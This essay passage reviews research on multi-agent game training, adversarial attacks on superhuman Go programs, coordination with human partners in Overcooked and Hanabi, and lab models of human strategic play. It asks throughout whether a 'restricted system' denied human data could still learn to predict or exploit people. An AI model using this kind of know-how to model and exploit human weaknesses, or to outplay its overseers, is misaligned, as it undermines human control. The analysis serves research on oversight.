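StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, seeing only what is near their own units. Its strategies tend to beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) used league training, in which learners play against a growing collection of saved programs. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes three types of learner, which differ mainly in whom they play.

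| Learner | Number | Opponents | Starts over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), old rivals it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or easier earlier versions while it is still losing badly | Each time a copy of it joins the league |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | One time in four when a copy joins |

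A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agent, so it may find one odd attack that works against no other player. The main agent then trains against that attack until it stops working. A league exploiter looks for strategies that no player in the league can beat. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 saved players.

A learner easily beats most saved players and learns little from them, so AlphaStar picks difficult opponents more often. If a learner beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>, where p is a positive number. Suppose p is 2 and the learner beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the learner meets the first opponent in 1 percent of its games, the second in 28 percent and the third in 71 percent. This way, the learner often faces a rare strategy that defeats it,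 which it would seldom meet if AlphaStar drew opponents uniformly from 900 players.

AlphaStar also learned a great deal from people. All the learners, including the exploiters, started as networks that imitated human players in 971,000 recorded games. A penalty then kept them close to the imitation network, a form of human regularization. The main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following build orders from human games, which are the sequences in which players construct their first buildings and units. Vinyals and colleagues measured these contributions in shorter training runs on one map, with one of the game's three races. In the table, each row from the fourth onward adds one ingredient to the row above. A program that does nothing has a rating of zero.

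| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation of people only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| Penalty for straying from imitation | 1400 |
| Human build orders | 1540 |
| Main exploiters | 1693 |
| League exploiters | 1824 |

The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points, an expected score of about 84 percent against the version without them. Human data added 1,391 points. Without it, the program was weaker than the easiest opponent built into the game, which is rated 418. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of discovering new strategies. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries to use aircraft, and random experiments almost never produce the long sequence of actions needed to use them well. As in Diplomacy, human data helped much more as a constant constraint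 than as a starting point. Reinforcement learning that started from human data gained only 84 points over pure imitation, and adding the penalty gained another 380.

Exploiters improved robustness more than the ratings suggest. A league of main agents alone scored 6 percent on a measure of how hard the whole league is to exploit, compared with 35 percent when main exploiters were added and 62 percent with both main and league exploiters. Plain self-play produced almost the same rating as AlphaStar's mixture of opponents (1519 against 1540), but the agents it trained were more likely to lose to their own earlier versions.

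The final version of AlphaStar played 90 games on the official servers under anonymous accounts and was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. The imitation network alone was rated above 84 percent. Vinyals and colleagues point out that opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so the result doesn't measure how well people could have exploited it in repeated games. AlphaStar also doesn't show that artificial variety can replace human data, because its exploiters began as imitations of people too. Much of what it learned from the recordings was probably knowledge of the game rather than of human weaknesses, and longer training might have supplied some of that knowledge without human data.

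### Populations that start from nothing

In 2017, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a more general method related to league training. PSRO keeps a list of policies for each player and a table of how they score against each other. It calculates an equilibrium for the table, trains a new policy as a best response to that equilibrium, adds the policy to the list and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with "always rock" gains "always paper". The equilibrium between those two is to play paper, so the next addition is "always scissors". The equilibrium of all three is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can improve on that. PSRO needs no human data, but each best response has to be good enough to be worth adding, and training responses that good was the main difficulty in StarCraft.

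Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained 30 programs together, without human recordings, to play Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. The programs played on randomly generated maps as both teammates and opponents. In a tournament with 40 people, they won more often than the human players, and people who had them as teammates rated them as more collaborative than other humans. Good reflexes helped, but the programs remained stronger when the researchers slowed their reactions and reduced their accuracy to human levels. The game may require few arbitrary conventions, since a teammate who escorts the flag carrier is useful under almost any plan, but the programs still clearly cooperated well with people they had learned nothing about.

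### What self-play missed in Go

AlphaStar's training included main exploiters because self-play leaves weaknesses that opponents can exploit. Such weaknesses remain even in Go, a two-player game with perfect information in which programs are far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker solely against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network the attacker could use to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateur human players could beat the attacker easily.

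In the best-known attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never played, so the flaw is not specific to one training run.

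Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained the program on hand-made positions of this kind, alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them, and tried a different type of network. Some defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found another version of the ring. The second defense, which is much like a small league, apparently taught the program to recognize particular rings but not the general principle. AlphaStar's main exploiters did become less successful as training went on, but each had limited time before it started over, so an attacker trained for longer might have found something.

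These results show that people can beat a much stronger system once another program has found its weakness, which might be useful to overseers of restricted systems. An exploiter finds the weaknesses of the program it trains against. The Go attacker learned a great deal about KataGo and almost nothing about people, as its losses to amateurs show. Training against such exploiters can make a system harder to beat, but it doesn't specifically teach the system where people are weak.

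### Kitchens with unfamiliar partners

In cooperative games, the risk is that a partner will do things differently from the partners a program trained with, not that it will look for the program's weaknesses. Most human studies of this problem use Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues tested programs in it with players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Programs from a small population that had trained together did poorly, as did programs trained by plain self-play. A program that had practiced with an imitation of a human player scored higher on average than either. Learners that train together can settle on the same habits, so having several of them doesn't guarantee much variety.

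*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains a program with a varied set of fixed partners. These partners are self-play programs trained separately from different random starting points, so each develops its own way of playing. FCP also includes versions of each partner saved early and midway through training, so their skill ranges from clumsy to expert. In an online study with 114 people, the FCP program scored higher than programs trained by plain self-play or with a partner that imitated human play, and participants preferred it. The less skilled partners were essential to its success, perhaps because training with them prepared the program to keep working when its partner is slow or in the way.

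FCP thus did at least as well as the program trained with human data. However, that program's training partner was cloned from a small number of recorded games, and such clones often behave erratically in situations the recordings don't cover. The comparison shows that training with a varied artificial population can work better than training with a poor human model, but it doesn't show that it works as well as training with a good one.

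#### Many kitchens in place of many partners

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the task rather than the partner. They illustrate this with a game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points for standing on different green squares. In a fixed grid, one pair of self-play programs may learn that the first player goes up and the second goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every game, a rule like "go up" no longer works, and the program has to respond to where its partner is heading. A program trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid it had never seen, close to the 0.955 of a player that always responds perfectly.

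For Overcooked, the researchers wrote software that can generate about 10<sup>17</sup> different kitchens, and used self-play to train a program called CEC across them. They then recruited 80 people through the website Prolific, half to play in each of two difficult kitchens. CEC had not trained in either kitchen, while each rival program had trained in the one where it played. CEC still scored higher than the self-play and FCP programs, but lower than E3T, which practices with a partly random copy of itself and tries to predict its partner's moves.

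Although E3T scored higher, participants gave CEC better ratings, and CEC collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC's tendency to adapt may have lowered its score when people followed an inefficient plan. The study didn't test a program trained on human data, so it can't show how far CEC falls short of one.

Simulations with 100 new kitchens show most clearly why training should vary the task. FCP and E3T scored zero in them, although FCP had trained with many partners and E3T with an unpredictable one. They had learned sequences of movements for one room. The earlier human studies tested programs in the same rooms where the programs had trained, so their results are limited as evidence about cooperation in general.

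#### Partners that avoid a place

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found a cheaper way to produce variety. They pick a situation that has come up in training, such as a player standing in a certain spot, and penalize the practice partner for getting close to it. The partner has to find another way to do the job, perhaps by walking around the kitchen in the other direction. The main program trains with many such partners and with copies of itself, and it receives no penalty of its own. Kang and colleagues compared the methods by pairing programs from separate training runs:

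| Method | Coordination Ring: with itself | Coordination Ring: with a stranger | Counter Circuit: with itself | Counter Circuit: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 287 | 41 | 158 | 32 |
| FCP | 159 | 166 | 103 | 107 |
| CEC | 203 | 175 | 82 | 52 |
| State blocking | 333 | 316 | 246 | 168 |

A "stranger" is a program trained by the same method from a different starting point. Self-play lost more than three quarters of its score with strangers in both kitchens. FCP's score did not drop with strangers, but it was mediocre with every partner. In Counter Circuit, CEC did worse than FCP, although Jha and colleagues had found that CEC did better with people. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on details of the setup.

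In the human part of the study, 40 participants each played 35 one-minute rounds, one with each of seven methods in each of five kitchens. State blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens, as well as the fewest collisions and the best ratings. Kang and colleagues tuned the strength of its penalty separately for each kitchen using tests with unfamiliar programs, which may have given it an advantage. Again, none of the programs they compared had trained on human play.

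#### Working out who the partner is

A program can also try to recognize its partner's style during the game. TALENTS starts with recordings of games between artificial players. A neural network learns to predict their moves and compresses each player's behavior into a short numerical description. Software then sorts these descriptions into groups. The program practices with partners generated from each group and learns a suitable way to play with each. In a real game, it compares the moves predicted for each group with the partner's actual moves, and plays the way it learned for the group that matches best.

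People may change their approach in the middle of a game, so TALENTS limits how certain its estimate of a partner's style can become. Suppose there are two possible styles, and each move a partner makes is four times as likely under one style as under the other. After 20 moves that fit the first style, ordinary updating would need 20 moves that fit the second to make the two equally likely. TALENTS redistributes a small share of the probability among all the styles after every move. If that share is 10 percent, the second style becomes more likely than the first after only two moves that fit it.

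*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) and a shorter paper by Li, Shi and colleagues, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), report the same human study of TALENTS. The researchers recruited 119 people online, each of whom played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens. After excluding inactive players and careless answers, they found that TALENTS scored significantly higher than two other programs. One had trained with the same kind of artificial population but without sorting it into styles, and the other had trained with generated partners. If the researchers used the standard analysis for this design, the reported degrees of freedom imply that 86 people remained in the score comparison and 64 in the ratings comparison.

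The study supports recognizing a partner's style over training one general response to everybody. But it included neither plain self-play nor a program with human data, so it doesn't measure how this approach compares with either. In simulation, TALENTS did worse than the simpler population-trained program in a kitchen where each player has a fixed role. According to the longer paper, TALENTS can also adapt only to new partners who behave like some of the players in its training data, though people in these kitchens apparently did behave that way.

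Training a program with more partners doesn't necessarily make it more adaptable. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round signaling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob earns a point for guessing the number, loses a point for a wrong guess, and gets nothing if he declines to guess. He then learns the true number. If Alice uses a separate signal for each number, Bob can decline three times while he learns her code, and then earn about 13 points. A Bob who cannot adapt would be right a quarter of the time if he guessed, losing half a point per round on average, so his best choice is never to guess.

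Ni and colleagues found that a program trained with a growing pool of Alices drifted toward this kind of fixed, cautious policy. Training several specialists and choosing between them during play worked better, and its advantage increased as the pool grew. Variety in training therefore helps only if the learning method teaches the program to tell partners apart.

### Hanabi and its hints

In Overcooked, players can see where their partner is walking and what they are carrying. Hanabi players have to infer much more from a few hints, so their conventions matter more. Other-play, a training method that shuffles the labels of equivalent options, scored well above ordinary self-play with human partners, but Hu and colleagues did not compare it with a program trained on human games.

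The higher score also did not mean that people would enjoy the partnership. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with an other-play program and with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The two programs did not differ significantly in score, but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot and mostly viewed the other-play program negatively as a teammate. A person who doesn't understand why a partner gave a hint can't easily build on it, even if the final score is acceptable.

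#### Hints that mean what they say

Off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a program to interpret past moves as if they were random. A hint that two cards are red then means only that those two cards are red, and the program learns to play well on that literal reading. In ordinary self-play, a player interprets a hint by inferring why a copy of itself would have given it, which is how private codes develop.

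The researchers then repeat the process with this literal-minded player in place of the random one. Because the literal-minded player tends to point out useful cards, the next version can infer that a card its partner mentions is probably useful. Each repetition adds another layer of inference. Separate training runs arrive at similar conventions because they all begin from the same random player. The method doesn't require a diverse population or any human data.

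#### A test with human proxies

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compared many of these methods by pairing them with the same partners. These partners were human proxies, trained on 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live by behavioral cloning followed by self-play with human regularization. The researchers published only 1,858 of the games so that others could test methods that need little human data. Most programs played 1,000 games with the proxies, with a maximum score of 25 per game.

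| Method | Human games used | Average score with human proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| FCP | None | 14.01 |
| Best response to a cloned player | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to a cloned player | 101,096 | 22.59 |

Off-belief learning closed about seven eighths of the gap between plain self-play and the program with the full set of human games, and it did better than the program with 1,858 games. A restricted system could therefore coordinate fairly well with these partners, and a leak of a couple of thousand games would not have helped it, at least with the methods tested. With 101,096 games, human data had an advantage of about a point and a half.

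Variety among partners was much less effective. FCP trained with 144 partners, drawn from 36 self-play runs, but scored only a tenth of a point higher than other-play. Dizdarević and colleagues trained it only once because of the compute required, so another run might have scored somewhat higher or lower. Still, this result fell far short of FCP's success with people in Overcooked.

The challenge also tests prediction separately from coordination. Dizdarević and colleagues measured how much probability each program gave to the moves that people chose in other recorded games. Behavioral cloning with the small data set predicted these moves better than off-belief learning did, but it scored only 2.12 with the proxies. It could roughly predict what people usually do, but a few errors were enough to lead it into unfamiliar positions, and three mistakes end a game with no points. Despite its weaker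 predictions, off-belief learning gave hints that its partners could use.

These scores reflect play with people only to the extent that the proxies play like people. The two-player proxies chose the same move as the person 63 percent of the time and gave hints about as often as people do. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested them against real players, which they call the ultimate check. All the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, a written collection of strategies popular on hanab.live, so the proxies represent one community. The program with the full data set also had an advantage because it trained with a clone made from the same games as its test partners.

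The three-player version looks harder for systems without human data. Other-play averaged 12.87, while the program that used all the available human games averaged 18.80. Dizdarević and colleagues could not include off-belief learning because they had no version trained for three players, so these results don't show whether it would have closed most of that gap too.

### Does variety have to resemble people?

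Training with a partner that avoids one corner of a kitchen for no reason helped programs cooperate with people, even though such a partner isn't much like a person. So did CEC's training, in which it played only with itself. However, TALENTS can't adapt to someone unlike any player it has practiced with, as its researchers acknowledge. These findings are compatible if training has to cover the choices on which people differ, but training partners can make those choices for reasons unrelated to people's. For example, a partner that walks clockwise because of a penalty is as useful for practice as one that does so out of habit.

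A person in a small kitchen has few such choices. They may go around the counter in either direction, take one job or the other, and be quick or slow. Five independent yes-or-no choices give 32 combinations, and a population of ordinary size can include them all. Thirty choices give over a billion. FCP's 144 partners in Hanabi could have covered every combination of at most seven such choices, even if all of the partners had been different. A program can avoid having to train with every combination by learning to recognize each choice separately, or by basing its play on something that all partners share, as off-belief learning does with the literal meaning of hints.

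Results from small kitchens are therefore a poor guide to tasks with many interlocking conventions, and Hanabi suggests that partner variety by itself doesn't scale well. The kitchens are also easy because the players share a goal, can see each other's actions, and have no reason to deceive. People can adjust to a rigid program during a round, so some of a team's score reflects the person's adaptability. A training population for Diplomacy would have to vary in motives as well as habits, and include players who bear grudges or break promises. An artificial population might contain such players, but the rules don't guarantee that they would be vindictive in the same situations as people.

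None of these studies measured whether variety helps a program exploit people. In their paper's social impact statement, Jha and colleagues write that nobody has properly studied whether a similar approach could produce a machine able to harm people it has never met. In principle it could, because some of the training opponents can happen to have the same weaknesses as people. A program that practiced rock-paper-scissors against players with every sort of bias would learn to recognize and exploit a fondness for rock, even without any information that people tend to have one. How much the program would gain against people depends on which weaknesses they have and how regular those weaknesses are.

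## Laboratory experiments on how people play

Economists and psychologists usually study how people depart from equilibrium by running experiments in which participants play small games and are paid according to the results. The equilibrium of these games is easy to calculate, so the researchers can compare it with people's choices and look for a rule that describes the difference.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

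In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so no number above 67 is worth picking. If everyone sees this, no number above 44 is worth picking either, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this version with 67 people in four sessions, for a prize of about $13 per round. The average first-round choice was 36.73, and nobody picked 0. The best choice would have been about 25.

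Nagel explains the first-round choices by how many steps ahead people reason. In what economists now call the level-k model, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random or settles on 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks about 22. A level-k player gives the best response to level k − 1, which here is 50 × (2/3)<sup>k</sup>. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps.

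The best guess depends on the mix of levels. Here is an invented example:

| Level | Guess | Share of players | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 20% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 40% | 13.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 30% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 10% | 1.5 |

The average is 31.5, so a player who knew the mix would guess 21. Only the level-0 guesses would be further from the target than the equilibrium guess of 0. Equilibrium play doesn't protect a player here because the game has many players, and the others' mistakes move the target away from 0.

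Nagel had each group play four rounds and announced the average after each one. By the last round, the session averages had fallen to between 3 and 17. But people did not seem to be reasoning more deeply, because the most common choice was still about two steps ahead, now counting from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

### Passing up money and turning it down

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. In a version that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested in 1992, the first player could take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other. Each time a player passed, the pot doubled and the other player could take the larger share. If both passed twice, the game ended, and the first player received $6.40 and the second $1.60.

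| Decision | Player | If they take: own payoff, other's payoff | How often people took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | $0.40, $0.10 | 7% |
| 2 | Second | $0.80, $0.20 | 38% |
| 3 | First | $1.60, $0.40 | 65% |
| 4 | Second | $3.20, $0.80 | 75% |

At the last decision, taking pays the second player $3.20 and passing pays only $1.60. The first player should expect the second player to take then, and so should take at the third decision. The second player should expect that and take at the second decision, so in equilibrium the first player takes 40 cents immediately. But against the people in this experiment, a first player who passed once and then took would have earned about $1.06 on average. Nagel notes that play in this game stayed far from equilibrium even as people gained experience, unlike play in the guessing game.

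In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this would offer almost nothing. In practice, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders reject about half of the offers below 20 percent. When anthropologists ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, the average offer in each society ranged from 26 to 58 percent.

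### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

People's slight preference for rock gives an opponent little advantage, but their choices also depend on what has just happened. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), Wang, Xu and Zhou had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six, with new random pairs each round. The most common choice in a group tended to move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

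*The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) describes this cycling as weak but persistent. Individual players showed no tendency to switch in a particular direction, but the cycle can still arise if the chance of repeating a choice depends on whether it won, tied or lost.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose winners repeat their choice 80 percent of the time, everyone else repeats theirs 40 percent of the time, and players who switch are equally likely to pick either alternative. If 60 percent of a large group plays rock and 40 percent plays paper, the next round will have about 31 percent rock, 44 percent paper and 25 percent scissors. Paper is now the most common choice because the players who won with it kept playing it. An outsider who knew the rule could play scissors and win an average of about 0.12 points per round.

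According to *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game*, the rule describes what people do but not how they come to do it, and it may result from simple learning. If so, a program might work out a similar rule from a general theory of learners, but the probabilities would still have to come from observing people.

### Formulas for imperfect players

The level-k model assumes, rather implausibly, that players at level 3 think everyone else is at level 2. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced in 2004, players believe that the others are spread over all the lower levels. The share of people at level h follows a Poisson distribution with mean m:

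f(h) = e<sup>−m</sup> m<sup>h</sup> / h!

A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower levels but overlooks everyone at level k or above, and so believes that the share at level h is

f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)), for h below k.

Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. With m = 1.5, a level-2 player in the guessing game thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. They expect an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so they guess 26.7 instead of 22.2. The average guess over all levels is about 33.5, fairly close to Nagel's 36.73.

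Both models assume that players always choose the best response to their beliefs. Logit quantal response assumes instead that people make mistakes, but that costly mistakes are rarer. If action a has an expected value of u(a), a player chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(η · u(a)) / Σ exp(η · u(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. At η = 0 the player chooses at random, and as η grows the player approaches a best response. With η = 0.1, someone chooses an option worth 10 points more than the alternative 73 percent of the time, but one worth a single point more only 52 percent of the time. This is the formula that piKL uses in Diplomacy when the other players' behavior is fixed, except that piKL starts from recorded human play where this formula starts from random choice.

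A logit quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies in which everyone responds in this noisy way and correctly anticipates the others' noise. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann gets 9 points if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, while Bob gets 1 point if they differ. In the ordinary equilibrium, Ann chooses heads half the time, because anything else would give Bob a reason to favor one side. The size of her larger prize affects only Bob's choice, and he chooses heads 10 percent of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium with η = 1, Ann chooses heads about 89 percent of the time and Bob about 31 percent. People in similar experiments tend to favor the option with the larger prize, so noise can explain some departures from the ordinary equilibrium that look like a distinct bias.

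### What networks learned from matrix games

In a matrix game, two players choose at the same time, and a table lists what each earns for every combination of choices. Economists have collected thousands of people's choices in such games, enough to compare these formulas with neural networks.

Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, trained a network on data from nine earlier studies. Its only input was the payoffs, and by design the order of the actions in the table didn't matter. It predicted choices better than the leading model of the time, which combined noisy responses, several levels of reasoning and an expert's description of how level-0 players choose. The network improved on that model by more than the expert description had improved on an earlier version.

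Hartford and colleagues also tried adding layers that imitate reasoning about the opponent's reasoning. These improved the fit to the training data but not the predictions for new data, so they left them out of the final network. People may still reason in steps, since the network may have represented the results of such reasoning in another way.

#### When a simple rule is enough

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, tried to predict the most common choice in games with three actions per player. They started with 86 games and 6,887 choices from six laboratory studies. They then added 200 games with random payoffs and 200 that an algorithm had designed to make people depart from level-1 play, which means choosing the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent chose at random. They had online workers play both new sets.

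| Rule | Laboratory games | Random games | Designed games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Pick an equilibrium action | 42% | 57% | 43% |
| Level 1 | 72% | 87% | 36% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 38% |
| Decision tree trained on human choices | 77% | 86% | 67% |

Fudenberg and Liang discovered the role of risk aversion by examining the nine laboratory games that the decision tree predicted correctly and level 1 did not. In one of them, the level-1 action paid 0, 35 or 100, for an average of 45, and another action paid 55, 40 or 20, for an average of 38. About two-thirds of people chose the second action. If each payoff is raised to the power 0.625, which reduces the weight of large prizes, the second action has the higher average. Adding this exponent to level 1 as a single parameter was enough to match the tree's accuracy.

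In the designed games, the best simple rule was to look for an equilibrium that both players prefer to every other equilibrium, which was right 65 percent of the time. Over all 486 games, level 1 with risk aversion was right in 330 and the equilibrium rule in 270, but at least one of them was right in 445. Choosing the better rule for each game would therefore have been right 92 percent of the time. Fudenberg and Liang trained a model to choose between the two rules based on features of the game, and it predicted better than either rule alone.

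#### How difficulty changes play

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger dataset of 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each participant played about 20 games online, against a different person each time and without learning the results. The researchers scored each model's accuracy on a scale from random guessing (0 percent) to a neural network trained on the same data (100 percent).

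| Model | Share of the network's improvement |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with separate noise for oneself and the opponent | 86% |
| Level 1, with noise that varies by game | 91% |
| Level 2, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with the mixture and noise varying by game | 97% |

All the models below the first row include risk aversion. The equilibrium's 22 percent makes it look more accurate than it is, because that figure measures only how well the predictions follow the differences between games. In their 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues report that the equilibrium's squared error was almost twice that of predicting a 50–50 split in every game. Equilibrium often predicts that everyone will make the same choice, which produces a large squared error when a third of them don't.

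The main discovery was that the noise in people's choices depends on the game. The researchers used a network to estimate η from the payoffs, then looked for features that explained its estimates. Choices were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were noisier when payoffs varied more, when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and when the options involved difficult trade-offs. For example, suppose option A pays 17 or 30, depending on the opponent, and option B pays 34 or 15. B is 17 better in one case and 15 worse in the other, but the averages differ by only one point. If B paid 34 or 31 instead, it would be better in both cases and the choice would be easy.

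Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new participants. People took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the index, but the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). In the original data, the features explained only about a third of the variation in estimated noise.

Some of the noise may reflect a concern for fairness rather than error. It was most strongly associated with inequality, measured by how far a player's highest possible payoff exceeded the opponent's. These models assume that people care only about their own payoffs, so giving up a few points to be fair would look like a mistake.

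### Could self-play supply this knowledge?

Self-play can supply some of this knowledge. A program that starts with random play and repeatedly switches to its best response passes through level 1, level 2 and so on, as off-belief learning does in Hanabi. Level 1 by itself predicted the most common choice in 87 percent of the random games. A restricted system could use the payoffs alone to calculate both level 1 and the equilibrium rule that did best in the designed games. But it would not know where people switch between the two rules, or that they usually stop after a step or two.

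It would also have to guess where people's reasoning starts. Random choice is a natural assumption, and in the guessing game it correctly gives 50, but this depends on the game having a visible middle. When other experimenters let people choose any number, including negative ones, first guesses no longer had this anchor. *ElementaryNet* (2025) calls the choice of level-0 behavior critical to predictive accuracy, because every higher level builds on it, and cites earlier work in which rules of thumb from cognitive science predicted people substantially better than random choice did.

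Fairness is even harder to derive. Noise can't explain how people play the ultimatum game, because a noisy responder who cares only about money would reject $2 half the time only if η were zero, and would then reject $5 just as often. People almost always accept an even split. A modeler can add a preference for equal outcomes with one or two more parameters, but the idea came from watching people. Self-play between programs that maximize their own winnings gives them no reason to turn down money, and it can't explain why average offers in one society are twice those in another.

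The parameters would take little data to estimate. Suppose people are all alike, the program knows their payoffs, and they choose the better of two options 73 percent of the time. About 500 choices are then enough to estimate η with a standard error of a tenth of its value. The noisy level-1 model with risk aversion in the study by Zhu and colleagues had only two fitted numbers, one for noise and one for risk aversion, and achieved 82 percent of the improvement that a network got from tens of thousands of choices. This weakens the premise that developers could withhold the human data that matters, at least for predicting what groups do in small games. Predicting an individual is harder, because people often choose differently in the same game.

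A few parameters are useful only if they carry over to new situations, and they do so fairly well between similar games. In the preprint by Zhu and colleagues, a level-2 model with fixed parameters explained 79 percent of the variation in held-out games from the main experiment and 81 percent in the 500 new games. Parameters carry over less well between different kinds of games. The best exponent for risk aversion was 0.625 in Fudenberg and Liang's laboratory games, 0.41 in their random games and 0.97 in their designed games, though the last value means little because the model fit those games so badly. In that study, the kind of game mattered more than who played it. When online workers played the laboratory games, level 1 predicted 68 percent of the most common choices, compared with 72 percent for the original participants.

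Expertise can matter much more than that. In 1997 the Financial Times ran the two-thirds game as a contest for its readers. Their average guess was about 19, roughly half that of Nagel's participants, so the winning number was 13. A program that had learned from the laboratory sessions would have guessed about 25, which is hardly closer to 13 than the equilibrium guess of 0. The contest doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the readers may have been better at such problems but they also had time to think and could ask others. But it shows that a program with an accurate model of one group can still lose to another.

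Observation can correct such errors quickly. In Nagel's experiment, people tended to pick about two-thirds of the previous average, so a good guess for the second round was two-thirds of that, or four-ninths of the first-round average. For the four sessions, this rule gives 17.6, 16.8, 14.6 and 16.2, while the winning targets were about 19.1, 13.5, 13.5 and 17.7. A program that entered in the second round would not need the assumption that people start from 50, because the announced average already reflects where they started.

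## Predicting recorded human moves, and how much data it takes

A model with two or three parameters can describe most of what people do in a small matrix game, but not what they do in chess, Go or traffic. There are enormous records of human behavior in all three, so researchers can hide part of a record, have a program predict it, and measure how accuracy changes with the amount of human data the program is trained on.

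### Go and chess without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares two DeepMind networks of the same design. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned entirely by self-play, while the other network was trained to imitate expert human games. The imitator was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it at Go within its first day of training. AlphaGo Zero was the worse predictor even though professionals make fewer mistakes than other players and so should be the easiest people for a strong program to predict.

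Online chess games come with the players' ratings, which let the 2020 study that introduced Maia show what self-play misses. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and tested each program on about 500,000 positions per band. They left out opening moves and moves made with little time on the clock. The table shows where some of the programs did best.

| Program | Best accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
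|---|---|---|
| Leela, early in its training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, partly trained | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

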